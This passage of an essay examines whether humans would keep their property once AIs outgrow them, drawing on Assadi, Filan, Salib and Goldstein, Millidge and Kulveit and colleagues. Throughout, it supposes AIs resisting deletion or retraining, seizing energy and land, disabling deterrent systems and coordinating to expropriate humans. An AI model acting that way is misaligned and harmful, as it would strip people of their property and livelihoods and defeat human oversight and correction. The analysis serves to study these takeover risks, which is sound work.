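Filan replied that AIs might develop ways of making agreements that humans could never understand. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand how Amazon works either, and Amazon does not rob him. He added that the comparison applies only to parties that started out under the same system of property. Even then, the comparison is weak evidence, because Amazon would gain almost nothing from taking an ice-cream cart and a government stronger than Amazon would punish the theft.

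Filan found pigs a harder case than ants, because a pig can understand in some sense that it does not want to die. If the fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people who expect AIs to surpass humans should be sparing animals now, in the hope that AIs will treat humans the same way. Filan had the impression that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi wondered whether his own argument meant he should become vegetarian again. He also said that animals do not spare one another either, and that most people have never thought about the matter, whereas AIs would know from the start that successors were coming.

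Someone who accepted the argument might still eat pork, because one person's diet has almost no effect on how AIs will behave. One AI among millions would be in the same position. It might want the rule to survive but prefer that other AIs make the sacrifices needed to keep it.

### Exceptions and a risk estimate

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world's economy. Such an AI would need nobody else's work and would have no rivals to learn from its example. The same is true of a group of AIs that could coordinate perfectly, but he thinks this is unlikely because even rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to make binding promises. AIs could exchange their code, but neural networks are so opaque that the code would not prove what an AI intended. They could also jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one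 party might hide a back door in it.

At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. Whether one happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, AIs that do AI research can improve faster and faster. Assadi thought it was about as likely as not that the number had recently been above one, but he expected research to yield less if AIs had to work with a fixed stock of chips and produce all their own data.

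Tasmania is Assadi's main historical exception. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before the British began to settle it in the early nineteenth century, and he describes the gap in technology as enormous. Colonists killed many Tasmanians, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi says the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could have negotiated with. That overstates the difficulty, since a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the last groups to surrender in the early 1830s, partly with promises that the government did not keep. The obstacle was therefore the commitment problem as well as the gap in technology.

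Humans and AIs would at least begin under the same laws, and the gap between them might open slowly. Filan noted that it would presumably become just as wide in the end. Assadi assumes that by then AIs would have depended on shared property law for so long that they could not easily replace it.

Assadi's argument is also mainly about total expropriation. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which he thought would let them live on far less land. They would then give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi suggests they might have needed only a tenth of their land, and he thinks the plan made economic sense for the United States, whether or not it was just. AIs behaving as sensibly as he expects could therefore take nine-tenths of humans' property.

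Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed much of the risk to an AI that grows very fast. The estimate does not cover smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them.

### Peace through trade

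In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They think humans and AIs would keep the peace because each would gain from trading with the other.

Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from the company's has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which attacking, for humans, includes switching the AIs off. Each cell gives the humans' payoff and then the AIs'.

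| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not help, because no court would survive to punish the side that broke it.

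Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. Enough impatience would make attacking the better choice however many trades were possible, although Salib and Goldstein say it would only increase the number needed. If each side values the next trade at 99.9 percent of the current one, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than a surprise attack would win.

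If humans or AIs expect the other side to attack, their best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this problem too, by showing AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to sell, the gains from trade disappear and the original game returns. Humans could still sell land and other resources, but only once. On their account, lasting peace requires human labor to remain worth buying.

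Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might gain from trading with humans even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might hire humans to maintain its servers, because human workers do not use up chips. But if it was short of energy, they write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark" rather than spend energy keeping them alive.

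Their case therefore fails where Hanson's comparison with retirees begins. Assadi uses an argument about obsolescence to try to explain why humans might be safe after that point.

The destruction a war would cause could still deter AIs. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side was equally likely to win. Each side would end up with 40 percent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. But if AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning, they could expect 79.2 percent and humans only 0.8 percent. Humans might then have to hand over almost everything to avoid a war, so deterrence could keep the peace without protecting human property.

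### Losing ownership without a seizure

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks humans could lose their dominant position as owners even if nobody took anything from them. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet, and many of those firms needed little outside money. Landowners knew too little about industry to charge factory owners the full amount a site was worth to them. The people who ran the new businesses understood them far better than outside investors did.

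Even small losses add up if they recur. If newcomers gain 1 percent of the original owners' remaining share each time the economy renews its capital, that share halves after 69 rounds. If they gain half of it each time, less than 1 percent of the original share is left after seven rounds. These rounds would come quickly in a fast-growing economy.

The comparison assumes that AIs can own what they earn, which no jurisdiction appears to allow. Millidge would prevent the dilution by not creating AIs that can act and support themselves independently over long periods. Assadi would let AIs own property and expects them to end up with most of it through wages and investments. He thinks this would favor peace, because AIs growing rich legally would have little need to rob anyone.

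Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, see the turnover of owners as a strength of markets. They think people who fear that the first to claim resources in space will own them forever are repeating Marx's mistake. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. But humans would be the early owners in an AI economy, so the more reliably markets displace early owners, the stronger Millidge's argument becomes.

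Dilution need not make humans poor if the economy grows fast enough. Dilution would also reduce what AIs could gain from seizing human-owned capital, as the table above shows.

Human owners with a tiny share of the economy could have little say over its rules. AIs could draft contracts that humans did not understand, lobby for favorable regulations, or support taxes on land and energy so high that idle owners had to sell. Courts would enforce these contracts, regulations, and taxes. An AI that expected to live on its savings would have reason to oppose a tax on all idle wealth, since it would have to pay too. But it could safely support a tax on things that only humans need, such as farmland.

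### States that no longer need people

Governments now depend on people for work, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is an important reason governments and economies serve human interests. Labor has received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AIs replaced human workers, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

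Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, humans remain rich but their decisions have less and less effect on what the economy produces. In the worse one, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this gradual loss of influence.

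Oil states come closest to a test so far. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while Saudi Arabia's rulers have given citizens generous benefits without letting them choose the government. But both states still rely on human soldiers and officials, which a fully automated state would not.

Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the essay on full automation with Trammell, is more hopeful. He compares AIs to American workers with six-figure incomes, who by his estimate give about a fifth of their pay to old people. They pay because the alternatives are to break the law or emigrate, not because they love rich retirees in other states. Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the burden stayed modest, but he would not expect them to accept a 99 percent tax or a ban on working.

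He also thinks humans should bring AIs into their legal system soon, while humans still own nearly all the chips, factories and money. If democracies made it too hard to use AI, the fastest growth might happen in a country with few taxes or controls.

Pensioners have advantages that human owners of capital would lack. They vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them have parents and expect to grow old. AIs would have no parents, though if Assadi's argument is right, they would expect something like growing old. Workers would also find it hard to organize against pensioners, while AIs might find it easy to organize against humans.

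Critics of Patel's comparison add that redistribution would last only if humans kept political power after losing their economic importance. They know of few groups that have managed this, and the European aristocracy did not.

### The six protections

Humans would have no skills that AIs needed. In the revolt model described earlier, removing humans would therefore destroy almost nothing beyond the damage from the fight itself and any loss of confidence among AIs. But useful skills did not save the property of Uganda's Asians or the Ottoman Armenians, so humans would lose less protection by lacking them than it might seem. The lack of skills would matter more after a seizure, because dispossessed humans could not rebuild their wealth by working the way many of Uganda's Asians did.

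The ability to leave would mostly protect AIs, not human owners. Patel's warning about a lightly regulated country implies that AI firms could escape human taxes by moving, but humans could not move out of AIs' reach. Owners can also make themselves less tempting to expropriate by threatening to destroy what they own. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that, if AIs seized power, would automatically destroy resources they valued. AIs would have a strong reason to disable such a system early, so building it might provoke the attack its builders feared.

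No human state could protect owners as the US government protected American oil companies, because the state would be weaker than the AIs taking the property. Other AIs would have to protect the owners. People might each have an AI to represent them, much as they now hire lawyers. But if two of these AIs disagreed about something no human could check, their clients would not know which one to trust.

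Humans might find allies more easily than past minorities did, because they are training the AIs that would become the majority. No wealthy minority in the earlier cases had so much influence over the character of the people around it. Humans would also be cheap to support. If feeding and housing all of them took a thousandth of the economy's output, AIs would need to care about them only a little to pay for it.

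Filan and Assadi both doubted that this goodwill could be relied on. Assadi believed that Anthropic's model Claude already had something like love for humans, but Filan pointed out that this was little evidence about other companies' models. Assadi also expected values to drift as AIs built and copied later AIs, and he did not rule out AI nationalism. Filan suggested that AIs trained to think a great deal about humans might be more likely to hate them than AIs with random goals. If training did produce lasting goodwill, that goodwill would protect humans, and the fear of being next would hardly be needed.

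Ordinary business ties might not make AIs allies of human owners. Human landlords, lenders and shareholders would live on payments from AIs and AI-run firms, and those AIs would gain if the people they paid disappeared. Indebted peasants in the Russian Empire were in a similar position when they attacked Jewish lenders.

Humans would start out owning nearly everything, under constitutions they wrote and with courts, contracts and property registers already working. Assadi thinks AIs that developed within this system would be stuck with it. But AIs would come to run the courts and armies too, and the commitment problem would then apply to human owners as it did to earlier owners. Voting rules might not help either. Goldstein and Salib warn that AIs that could vote and easily copy themselves could overwhelm an election, and they would deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep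 their activities private. A government that depended on AIs for its revenue and defense would find such limits hard to enforce.

The remaining protection is AIs' fear that they would be expropriated next, which requires many independent AIs with something to lose. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one system, all with the same goals, might act as a single decision-maker. A few such systems could divide human property among themselves with little to fear from the precedent.

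The fear would also be stronger if humans and AIs owned the same kinds of property in the same ways, for instance through shares in the same investment funds. Seizing whole companies would then hurt AIs too, as it would have hurt many black savers in South Africa. But expropriators can target particular owners if they have a list of who owns what, like the Nazis' register of Jewish assets.
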